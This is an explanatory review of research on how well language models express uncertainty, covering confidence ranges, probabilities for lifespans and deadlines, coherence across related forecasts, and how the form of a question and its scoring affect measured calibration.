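People sometimes give about the same range no matter how certain they are asked to be. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether language models do this too.

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models on about 6,900 numerical questions from company finance, medicine and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Each prompt asked for a range at one of five confidence levels, from 60% to 95%. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained 69% of the correct MMLU answers at the 60% level and 67% at the 95% level. On the finance questions, the share rose only from 17% to 21%. Bahaj and colleagues found no correlation between the requested level and the width of the range.

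In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found something similar with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people would know. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions from a school science competition. The models gave both bounds as whole powers of ten. Ranges meant to be 99% certain contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% certainty, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

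Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough, and that the shortfall grows as the level rises. Removing the confidence level from the prompt lowered coverage from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6.

| Study | Models compared across levels | Questions | Levels | Result as the level rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
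| Bahaj and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini | Finance, medicine, general knowledge | 60–95% | Coverage nearly flat |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model | Estimates in powers of ten | 90–99.8% | Coverage nearly flat |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | News forecasts | 80–95% | Ranges wider, but too narrow |

Some of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured width. Bahaj and colleagues correlated the confidence level with the raw width of each range, but their MMLU answers run from −128 to almost 10 trillion. When widths differ that much between questions, a model could double every range and the correlation would still be close to zero. Their prompt, as printed, also says the lower bound of a 95% range has a 52.5% chance of being above the answer, when the correct figure is 2.5%. If the models received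 that version, the instructions contradicted themselves.

The hit rates are better evidence because they do not depend on the size of the numbers, but they can fail to show that ranges have widened. Any sensible range will contain the answer if the model knows the fact, and doubling the range won't help if the model is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Widening the ranges therefore changes the hit rate only on questions between these extremes, and an exam of facts may have few of those.

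Rounding to whole powers of ten can also hide widening. Suppose a model's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Its 90% range should extend 0.8 powers of ten on either side of its best guess and its 99% range 1.3, but both round to 1. Still, the interval scores suggest that the ranges widened little. The penalty for a miss is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score was also about ten times as large (322 against 31), so its 99% ranges came hardly any closer than its 90% ranges to the answers they missed.

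After allowing for these problems, the most likely explanation is that small, older models mostly ignored the requested level and that larger, newer ones respond to it too weakly. The evidence is indirect, because none of the three studies gave both kinds of model the same questions. The newer models still did better than the computer science students in Jørgensen and colleagues' study, whose ranges did not widen at all.

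Bahaj and colleagues found that even the older models varied the width of their ranges. Relative to the size of the numbers, the ranges were widest for the finance questions, where the models did worst, and narrowest for MMLU, where they did best. The models seem to have had some information about how hard a question was, but they did not use the percentage in the prompt to turn that information into a suitable range.

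### A partial view of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose that each of a model's answers draws on only a slice of its distribution. For example, a model's knowledge might support the whole bug-fix curve, but each answer would use a randomly placed slice containing 65% of the probability as if it were the whole curve. Asked for a 90% range, the model would give the 5% and 95% quantiles of the slice. A slice from the middle gives 34 to 106 minutes, compared with 19 to 190 for the whole curve. A slice starting at the shortest durations gives 16 to 74 minutes, and one ending at the longest gives 49 to 218.

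Each of these ranges holds 90% of a 65% slice, or 58.5% of all outcomes. In general, if the slice holds a share β of the probability and the prompt asks for a range with probability 1 − α,

coverage = β · (1 − α).

Coverage approaches a maximum of β as the requested level approaches 100%. That would explain why coverage levels off, and the maximum would show how much of the distribution the model uses. The naive sampling model of human ranges has a similar maximum, set by the number of cases a person remembers.

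If the theory is right, asking the same question many times should recover the tails. The slice starts at a random point i on the probability scale, anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The lower bound that the model gives is therefore at i + αβ/2 on the full curve. Over many answers, these positions are spread evenly over a stretch of length 1 − β that begins at αβ/2. The α/2 quantile of the positions is

αβ/2 + (α/2) · (1 − β) = α/2,

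which is where the lower bound should have been. The slice size cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. In the example, the lower bounds vary from 16 to 49 minutes, and 5% of them are below 19 minutes, the true 5% quantile. The 95% quantile of the upper bounds is likewise 190 minutes.

FermiEval's data are a weak test of this theory, because a model ignoring the requested confidence level would explain them at least as well. With a 65% slice, the theory predicts coverage of 58.5% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63% and 64%, each with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

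The lower levels in Bahaj and colleagues' study test the theory much more strictly, and the results contradict it. A 60% range taken from a slice can't contain more than 60% of outcomes, yet GPT-4o-mini's 60% ranges contained 69% of the MMLU answers, and 81% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The theory could allow for questions on which the model's distribution contains only the correct answer, since every slice would include it. But coverage on the remaining questions should still have risen by more than half between the 60% and 95% levels, and overall coverage fell slightly.

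Epstein and colleagues did not try pooling repeated answers, but Bahaj and colleagues did something similar. They combined three ranges for the same question and level into one, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. With only three answers, this is nearly the same as taking the extreme quantiles that the theory calls for. The theory also predicts how much coverage should improve, because three randomly placed slices should together cover, on average, half of the probability that one slice leaves out.

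| Questions to GPT-4o-mini, 95% level | One range | Three ranges combined | Prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21% | 36% | 60% |
| Medicine | 60% | 71% | 79% |
| MMLU | 67% | 76% | 82% |

Combining the ranges helped, but less than predicted, especially on the finance questions. The repeated answers probably shared an error that combining them could not remove. Asking an agent for a range several times and keeping the outer bounds may still be worthwhile, but if the agent assumes human working speed every time, all its ranges will be too high.

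Other ways of reusing the answers did worse. Averaging the three ranges changed coverage by less than four percentage points. When Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini its earlier ranges and asked for a better one, coverage fell on all three sets of questions, including from 68% to 59% on MMLU.

### Ranges calculated from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to get ranges from GPT-4o-mini without asking it for a range. They asked the model to give its answer as a power of ten, writing only the whole-number exponent, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. Starting with the most likely number, they added up the probabilities until the total passed the requested confidence level. The lowest and highest numbers included were the bounds of the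 range.

| Requested level | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The two methods differ in more than the form of the question, so comparing them does not by itself show that the model knows how uncertain it is and only fails to put it into words. With stated ranges, the model has to judge its own uncertainty and express it as two numbers. With token probabilities, the model answers a question about a single number, and the researchers calculate the bounds from the probabilities behind its reply. For a person, the nearest equivalent would be to calculate a range from how strongly each possible answer came to mind.

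The model could also reason briefly before stating a range, whereas the token probabilities came from the start of its answer. Epstein and colleagues argue that a model's own reasoning makes it more confident, so this difference alone might affect the comparison. They also describe using the training questions to adjust the spread of the probabilities, but the stated ranges had no such adjustment.

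Higher coverage did not always mean better ranges. At the 90% level, the ranges from token probabilities had a worse average interval score than the stated ones (33.3 against 27.9), because their extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. They scored better at 95% and 99%. The method also needs token probabilities, which the other companies' services did not provide in enough detail. It would be harder to use for durations, because "45 minutes" and "three quarters of an hour" start with different tokens but mean the same thing.

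### Ranges for the work that remains

These tests ask about facts or public events, while an agent forecasting its own runtime predicts the result of its own behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested something closer to this. They recorded complete runs by five models, replayed each run up to a given step, and asked the model that had produced it for a range for the number of tokens remaining. The model could also answer that it could no longer finish within its budget.

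On software bugs, the share of ranges that contained the true figure ran from 6.5% for Qwen3 235B to 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant, counting only successful runs. The best results were 46% on a box-pushing puzzle and 37% on search questions. Lin and colleagues did not specify a confidence level, so these figures don't measure exactly how overprecise the models were. The prompt asked for a range "as tight as possible while still covering the true remaining token budget", and a model could reasonably have given more weight to tightness than to coverage.

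The ranges tended to be too low as well as too narrow. In all four environments and for all five models, the true amount was above the range more often than below it. Across models and environments, hit rates were lower where the midpoints were more biased (a correlation of −0.67) and higher where the ranges were wide enough (0.62). Widening such ranges equally in both directions would add much of the extra width at the low end, where misses are rarer.

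Only the fourth environment asks for a range of time. A model runs a simulated warehouse business and forecasts the weeks, storage space and money it still needs to reach a target. Hit rates were between 17% and 50%, but the published figures do not separate the weeks from the other two resources. The weeks also involve little uncertainty, because every run lasts twelve two-week turns and a model can find the time remaining by subtraction. The environment is therefore a weak test of whether models can give ranges for uncertain durations.

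Lin and colleagues' score is also a poor fit for durations. It gives zero to any range that excludes the true value or is at least as wide as that value. The accurate forecaster's 90% range for the bug fix, 19 to 190 minutes, is 171 minutes wide, so it scores zero unless the task takes between 171 and 190 minutes. A model trained to maximise this score would learn to give narrow ranges, even when wide ones are correct.

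Training can considerably change the width of a model's ranges. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of ranges for the box-pushing puzzle. When the examples extended 10% either side of the true number of remaining tokens, the model's ranges contained the true number 26% of the time. When they extended 1,000 tokens either side, the model's ranges contained it more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were much less accurate and the ranges were very wide for a task with a limit of 2,500 tokens.

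The main experiments on task time, those by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko and in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models for single numbers. So did *BRIDGE* (2026), which asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes a human expert would need.

The errors in those single numbers show how wide a good range would have to be. In AgentTime, Fable 5.1 overestimated by a factor of 1.3 on average, and its errors had a log standard deviation of about 1.2. If the errors are roughly log-normal, a forecast of 15 minutes needs a 90% range of about 1.6 to 83 minutes, with an upper bound more than 50 times the lower one. A model with more information about the particular task could justify a narrower range, but the results on other quantities suggest that models would give narrower ranges with or without that information.

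## Language models asked for the probability of a given time

People are less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one, though the improvement is smaller if the range is built around their own forecast. The most thorough test of language models on this kind of question uses human lifespan, a duration that insurers understand very well.

### How long will he live?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a set of 808 questions. In a typical question, the model predicts the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 5 years of the truth. The questions differ in the person's sex and current age, and in the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

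The researchers did not need real people's dates of death, because US life tables give the chance of dying at every age. Let qᵢ be the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. A person now aged a reaches age i with probability

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) · (1 − qₐ₊₁) · … · (1 − qᵢ₋₁).

If the model guesses age k, the true probability that the guess is within the margin r is the sum of Sᵢ · qᵢ over all ages i from k − r to k + r. Each stated probability can therefore be compared with a true probability instead of a single hit or miss, so luck does not affect the score.

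The eleven models overestimated the probability with a margin of one year, giving 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%, and underestimated it with a margin of 20 years, giving 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. These averages combine very different results from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
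|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated probabilities that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

To calculate the calibration error, Michael and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by stated probability, measured the gap between the average stated and average true probability in each bin, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.037 means an average gap of about 4 percentage points. A model that answered 54% to every question would also have a low error, but the correlations show that the reasoning models' answers tracked the true probabilities.

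Both groups chose ages well. The best possible guesses would have been close enough 56.8% of the time on average, only a few points more than either group achieved. The chat models' large calibration error therefore comes almost entirely from their probabilities.

Some models may have relied on memorized life tables. Another model checked the written reasoning and found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from OpenAI's o3, and almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7's calibration error was still only 0.040, so good calibration on these questions evidently does not require the exact tables. But training data contains a great deal about how long people live and very little about how long a model's own tasks take, so LifeEval probably shows models at their best. The models tested are also old by now, the newest being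 from 2025.

### Too sure on narrow ranges, not sure enough on wide ones

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Michael and colleagues found the effect outside LifeEval too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly answered 42% of a set of logic problems from a law school admission test and 98% of a set of reading questions. Its average confidence was 81% on the logic problems and 84% on the reading questions.

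LifeEval can measure the effect more precisely because the difficulty of each question is known. The researchers defined difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess would be close enough, and measured how fast overconfidence rose with it. The slope is 0 if a model's confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises, and 1 if its confidence never changes, since each point of difficulty then adds a point of overconfidence. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average stated probability of 80%, so the margin in the question had almost no effect on its answers.

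Random error alone can produce a hard-easy effect, even in a forecaster with no tendency to be too sure. Suppose a model gives the correct probability for three quarters of the questions. For the rest, it gives an answer that belongs to some other question, chosen at random, and these stray answers average 54%. On questions where the true probability is 10%, its average answer is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 54% = 21%.

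On questions where the true probability is 90%, the same calculation gives 81%. The model looks overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, but its average confidence across the whole set is exactly right.

Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the reasoning models, whose average stated and true probabilities are within a point of each other. It cannot fully explain the results for the chat models, which were almost 14 points too confident on average. Calling the error noise is also a little odd, because the margin is given in the question. People taking a trivia quiz may not know which questions are hard, but anyone can see that "within 1 year" is harder than "within 20 years". The chat models seem to have had trouble turning the width of a range into a probability, and software developers have similar trouble with narrow ranges around their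 own estimates.

Michael and colleagues count three ages at death as within one year of a guess and 41 as within 20 years. If ages at death followed a bell curve around the guess, the true probabilities of 9.6% and 92.0% would both imply a standard deviation of about 12 years. The models' stated probabilities would imply about 3 years for the narrow margin (34.2%) and about 16 for the wide one (80.5%). This calculation is rough because it combines people of different ages, but the models' answers for the two margins plainly do not fit one sensible curve.

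### From a margin to a fixed date

A LifeEval question is similar to a fixed-horizon question, but it asks for the probability of an interval around the model's own guess, k, which is F(k + r) − F(k − r). A fixed-horizon question such as "Will he die by the age of 80?" asks for F(80). Bias affects the two formats differently. In LifeEval, a guess that is badly off in either direction makes a hit less likely, which pushes the model towards overconfidence. With a fixed date, overestimating durations makes the probability too low, and underestimating them makes it too high.

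Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol short descriptions of cancer patients and asked for the probability that each would be alive at 21 fixed times, every six months from the present to ten years ahead. The model gave all 21 probabilities in a single answer. Each patient had one of five kinds of cancer, and the records came from one public and one private collection.

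The model's average survival curves were close to the real ones for about the first three years in the public records and the first five in the private ones. After that they were mostly too low, meaning the model predicted too many deaths by the later dates. It was also worse than a statistical model trained on similar records at predicting which of two patients would die sooner. For prostate cancer patients in the public records, it was right about 75% of the time, while the statistical model was right 82% of the time. Its probabilities failed a formal calibration test for at least eight of the ten combinations of cancer type and record collection.

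The model may have been pessimistic because much of what doctors have published about ten-year survival describes patients treated long ago, when treatments were worse, but Zambrano Chaves and colleagues did not test this. The comparison at long horizons is also less certain, because fewer patients have been followed for that long. Still, the error changed with the horizon, so the model would have looked much more accurate in a study that asked only about two years than in one that asked only about eight.

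### What one deadline implies about another

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a date. The answers for different dates have to obey a simple rule. Anything that has happened by June has also happened by December, so

P(by December) = P(by June) + P(between June and December).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability for the later deadline cannot be lower than for the earlier one. This holds only for questions about whether something will have happened *by* a date. ForecastBench, a test of forecasting models, asks some questions at eight horizons from 7 days to 10 years. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes these as asking whether a quantity will be above its present value *on* each date. A share price can be above its present value in June and below it in December, so these probabilities can rise or fall as the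 date gets later.

The rule does not say how much the probability should rise. For that, a forecaster needs to know how the chance is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that if the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next month is always the same. Earthquakes are a common example. abstraction, in *Decay Functions*, a post about a forecasting pipeline, points out that the chance of a major one in Seattle next month is about the same in January and in December. If the monthly chance is p, the event fails to happen for n months in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

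P(within n months) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an event's chance of happening stays the same each month, a 10% chance in one month becomes 72% in a year, and a 40% chance in a year means about 12% in three months and 4% in one. The forecast for a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without the event. If the chance was 40% in January for the calendar year and nothing has happened by July, it should be about 23% for the rest of the year.

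Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance of happening within a year and a 30% chance of happening within a month. These answers obey the rule, but they imply a 30% chance in the first month and an average of 1.4% in each month after it. That could be right if the event depends on a decision due next week. For an earthquake, it would mean the model had hardly taken the deadline into account.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to split the time before the target date into intervals, estimate the probability for each one and combine them. This forces the model to consider the length of the period, but it also magnifies small errors. If the true monthly chance is 5%, the chance over a year is 46%. A model that estimates 10% a month would arrive at 72%, which is 26 points too high.

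A constant hazard describes a task poorly, because the work has to be done before the task can finish. On the bug-fix curve, the chance of finishing within 30 minutes is 16%. With a constant hazard, the chance of finishing within 120 minutes would then be about 50%, but on the curve it is 84%. An agent that extrapolated from its short-horizon answers with the earthquake formula would be far too pessimistic about the longer horizon.

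### Asking separately and asking together

A model that gets each deadline in a separate conversation cannot compare its answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models this way, asking logically related questions one at a time and checking the answers against ten rules. Under one of these rules, if one event implies another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. This rule covers deadlines because an event that happens by an early date has also happened by any later date.

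OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, broke this rule in 27% of the cases taken from forecasting websites and 18% of those built from news articles. The researchers ignored small violations. For probabilities near 50%, they counted only violations at least about as bad as giving an event a 60% chance of happening by June and a 50% chance by December.

The same model did worse on other rules. In more than half of the cases, it broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. This does not show that it understood implications better, because an equality can fail in both directions and an implication in only one. Even two random answers would satisfy an implication half of the time. The figures for implications also cover every kind, not only those about deadlines. Paleka and colleagues suggest a separate test for ordered series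 of forecasts as an extension, and connect it to scope insensitivity, people's tendency to give much the same answer whatever the size of the thing they are asked about.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared asking models about deadlines separately with asking about them together. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, which is possible only if the probabilities contradict each other. For example, suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an event will happen by June and a 20% chance that it will happen by December. A gambler sells the model a $1 bet on June for 30 cents and buys a $1 bet on December from it for 20 cents. She keeps the 10-cent difference if the event happens by June, because the payouts cancel, or if it hasn't happened by December, because neither bet pays. If it happens between June and December, she also wins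 $1.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, which here is 10 cents on $2, or 0.05. This is also the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, measured by how far the answer that changes most has to move. Here, moving both forecasts by 5 points, to 25%, is enough.

Fifteen models were given 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with 14 overlapping questions in separate sessions. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. To become coherent, the first model's answers needed to move by about a fifth of a percentage point and the second's by about 20 points. Only the second change is large enough to matter to someone making a plan. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

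The researchers then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B:

- Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence.
- Pairing each event with its opposite reduced it, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.
- Irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent, even the remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a user's optimism about the share.

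Most of the incoherence came from stable answers that were inconsistent with each other, not from random variation between runs. The model could make its answers consistent when it saw the related questions side by side. The effect of an irrelevant number suggests that the deadline in a question may also influence models, as it does people.

Questions linking two days produced more incoherence than the same number of questions with fewer logical links. But the events all concerned returns on particular days, none had a deadline, and the tests of different prompts used only one model. It is a reasonable guess that asking for the probabilities for 30, 60 and 120 minutes in one prompt would make them rise in the right order, as it would for a person who can see all three numbers.

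Consistent forecasts are not necessarily accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repaired its own contradictions, and it became more consistent on the rules used for the repairs but not reliably more accurate. A model that gives 40% for every deadline from next week to next century satisfies the ordering rule, because it never gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one.

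### Do models respond enough to the deadline?

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses five real news stories, such as the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, with the names replaced and the dates shifted so that models would not recognise them. Six models read each story up to some date and gave probabilities for what would happen next. Almost half of the questions asked whether the same event would happen within progressively longer windows, from 7 to 90 days.

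These were the hardest questions. Leaving them out raised the models' average score from about 67 to 74, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to models relying too heavily on the assumption that whatever is in the news will continue in the near future. If so, their probabilities are too high for the short windows, as one would expect from a model that gives too little weight to the deadline.

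The scoring makes that conclusion less certain. The main score is based on the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes 60% expects 52 points for saying 60% and 60 points for saying 100%. Honest forecasters therefore lose points when the outcome is uncertain, and a series of growing windows is likely to include some uncertain ones around the time the answer changes from no to yes. The models' ranking stayed the same under proper scoring rules, but that comparison did not examine the growing windows separately. Wang and colleagues also do not report how much the probabilities rose between 7 and 90 days, which would answer the question directly.

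The other results suggest that the models tend to give low probabilities. The scores imply that the six models gave an average of about 60% to events that happened and 24% to events that did not. About half of the events happened, but the average forecast was about 42%. GPT-5.5 averaged 48%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 31%. These figures are rough because the scores weight some questions more than others. The researchers also chose the even split, and a model that expects most proposed events not to happen may be right outside the test.

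Other evidence on dated events is mixed. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which models' probabilities for future events were often overconfident. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found the opposite problem in its own agents, which sometimes did good research and then backed away from the conclusion. Asked whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by December 31 without a US veto, Claude Opus described how it could happen and gave it a probability of 8%. The Council adopted one on November 17. This single outcome is only weak evidence that the forecast was too low, since about one in twelve events with an 8% probability should happen.

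*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that forecasts are generally more accurate when made closer to the date the answer will be known. This does not show that models respond to the deadline itself, because they also have more recent news by then.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes another problem with collecting examples like the UN resolution. A question can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only once the deadline has passed. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, at a constant hazard. After one year, about 67 of them have happened. Only those questions have resolved, all of them "yes", so the forecaster seems to have been much too cautious.

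The effect also appears in real data from the forecasting website Metaculus, where only 35 of 2,018 events had been settled before a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent at the same forecasts. Lehmann recommends scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed or, better, collecting a probability distribution over time. If a forecaster gives a probability for each year, the first year's forecast can be scored without waiting for later years.

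## Comparing the forms on the same question

In the tests by Epstein and colleagues, models' ranges were meant to contain the answer 99% of the time but did so only about 65% of the time. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested gave probabilities that were off by only about 4 percentage points. The two studies differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that users should ask agents for probabilities instead of ranges.

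### Different questions, models and scores

Epstein and colleagues asked for rough estimates of obscure quantities, while Michael and colleagues asked about human lifespans, which are much better documented. Accuracy also depends on the kind of model. Chat models were off by 15 points on the same lifespan questions, so asking for a probability does not guarantee a good answer.

Scores for ranges and scores for probabilities aren't comparable either. The overprecise forecaster in the bug-fix example looks much worse when a researcher checks its ranges than when they check its probabilities. On the probabilities, it can even seem free of overconfidence, because its probabilities of finishing within 30 and 120 minutes (1% and 99%) average 50%, and so do the true probabilities.

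Separating these influences requires an experiment that gives the same model the same questions in each form. In December 2026, searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive found no study that asked one model about the same durations as a point estimate, a range and a fixed-horizon probability. The searches did not cover company blogs or the wider web, so one may exist. The forecasts in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study and in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* were all single numbers. Hobor and colleagues collected both a best estimate and a range for their population statistics, but in the same prompt, so one answer could influence the other.

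### Parameters, quantiles and little difference

The nearest controlled comparison is in *OpenEstimate*, which uses 178 statistics calculated from data on health, pay and company finance. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, described their uncertainty about such statistics in three ways:

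- by choosing a distribution and giving its parameters
- by giving the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles
- by giving a mean and a standard deviation

The researchers could score all three the same way because each answer describes a whole distribution. They report that none of the settings they varied, including the form of the answer, had a "consequential impact" on performance. They show the comparison only in a chart, without a table of numbers, so there may be a modest difference between the forms.

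A difference between formats as large as some of those found in people would have been hard to miss. When Haran, Moore and Morewedge had people spread probability over bins, the share of 90% ranges that contained the truth rose from 54% to 77% for dates of US presidents. If errors follow a bell curve with no bias, the same change in a model would raise the share of true values in the middle half of its distribution from 24% to 38%. With 178 statistics, the standard error of each share is less than 4 percentage points. The change would also cut one of the study's measures, a calibration error, from about 0.52 to 0.25. Each quarter of the model's distribution should contain 25% of the true values, and this error is the sum of the four absolute deviations from 25%. A change of only a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, though.

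The bigger weakness is that the prompts differed more in form than in substance. The prompt for parameters told the model to decide on the median first and take its logarithm, then check that the implied median and mean made sense. It also told the model to explain its parameters in terms of quantities such as quantiles and intervals. A model that followed these instructions would have worked with quantiles before giving any parameters. The quantile prompt also asked the model to choose a type of distribution. It explained that there should be "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below" the lowest quantile, and included three worked examples.

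None of the three forms was a fixed-horizon question or gave the model a range to judge. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an agent would do better with "How likely are you to finish within 30 minutes?" than with "Give a 90% range".

### Eight ways to get one probability

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark of questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Its default prompt asks for the probability of each outcome. The researchers compared this prompt with seven alternatives, using five models and 100 events. The table shows their results averaged over the models.

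| How the probability was obtained | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.177 | 0.074 |
| Shorter prompt | 0.175 | 0.066 |
| Longer prompt | 0.175 | 0.079 |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 0.174 | 0.074 |
| Average of these four prompts | 0.173 | 0.072 |
| Average of asking for "yes" and asking for "no" | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| Share of "yes" in ten yes/no answers | 0.243 | 0.099 |
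| Share of "yes", weighted by stated confidence | 0.198 | 0.076 |

Rewording the request made almost no difference. Asking ten times for a yes or no was much worse, with a Brier score hardly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. The researchers attribute this partly to the coarse steps of 10% that ten answers allow. But random variation in ten answers can add at most 0.025 to the expected score, and the score rose by 0.066. A more likely explanation is that the model answers a yes/no question with whichever outcome is more probable. A model that assigns an event a 70% probability may answer "yes" all ten times, which produces a forecast of 100%.

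*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times, with its randomness set low, to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, and every answer was Chicago's O'Hare airport. When they asked once for a whole distribution, the model listed 35 destinations. So a user who asks an agent many times for a single duration and treats the spread of the answers as its uncertainty will probably get a range that is far too narrow.

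Asking for the probability of both "yes" and "no" improved calibration for four of the five models, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models lean towards "yes". For a task, the equivalent would be to ask how likely the agent is to have finished within 30 minutes and how likely it is to still be working then. All the methods in the table give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so the table doesn't compare them with ranges.

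### When the measurement decides the winner

Other experiments have found that question form strongly affects models' confidence in their answers to factual questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares three measures of confidence: the probability the model gives to its answer being true, a percentage it states when asked, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error was 0.23 with the first method, 0.51 with percentages and 0.44 with phrases. In the larger 70B model, percentages did better than phrases. The researchers converted the phrases to evenly spaced numbers, which may account for some of the error with phrases.

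*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a comparison like this can depend on details that are easy to overlook. Kim and Kang gave five open models questions from four sets and recorded each answer and the model's stated confidence in it. They also calculated a token score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. They then kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and recalculated the token score with different text before each answer.

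An answer's token score averaged 0.15 when only the question preceded it, compared with 0.73 under the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability. The difference in calibration error between stated confidence and the token score changed by 0.287 on average, close to the average size of the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change in prompt reversed which of the two measures was better.

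Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and even two prompts that did not mention confidence could favour different measures. So an experiment that includes a paragraph of advice in its range prompt but not in its probability prompt could end up measuring the effect of the advice.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether the form of the question changes how models respond to new information. Models estimated the probability of a statement, such as that it has rained, given wet ground and umbrellas. In a separate session, they estimated it with a sentence of new information added, such as that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which weakens the evidence for rain. They gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged.

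In all 15 setups, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In many setups, though, the new sentence also moved the average less than it had moved the single estimate, with a difference of up to 13.7 points. Since nobody knows the right probability for these statements, the experiment can't show which form is more accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares single and multiple estimates on other tasks and concludes that multiple estimates don't reduce bias in every case.

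The effect on extreme answers would matter for an agent that reports its progress. If the agent first gives a 100% chance of finishing by noon, good news can't raise that probability, so the user can't tell whether the agent has taken the news into account.

### Is the null result surprising?

In *OpenEstimate*, GPT-4o and o4-mini did about equally well with parameters and quantiles. People's ranges improve a great deal when they judge a range instead of producing one, or when they spread probability over a whole scale, but whether the question fixes a probability or a value makes little difference. *OpenEstimate* compared ways of producing a distribution, so even the human studies give little reason to expect a large effect.

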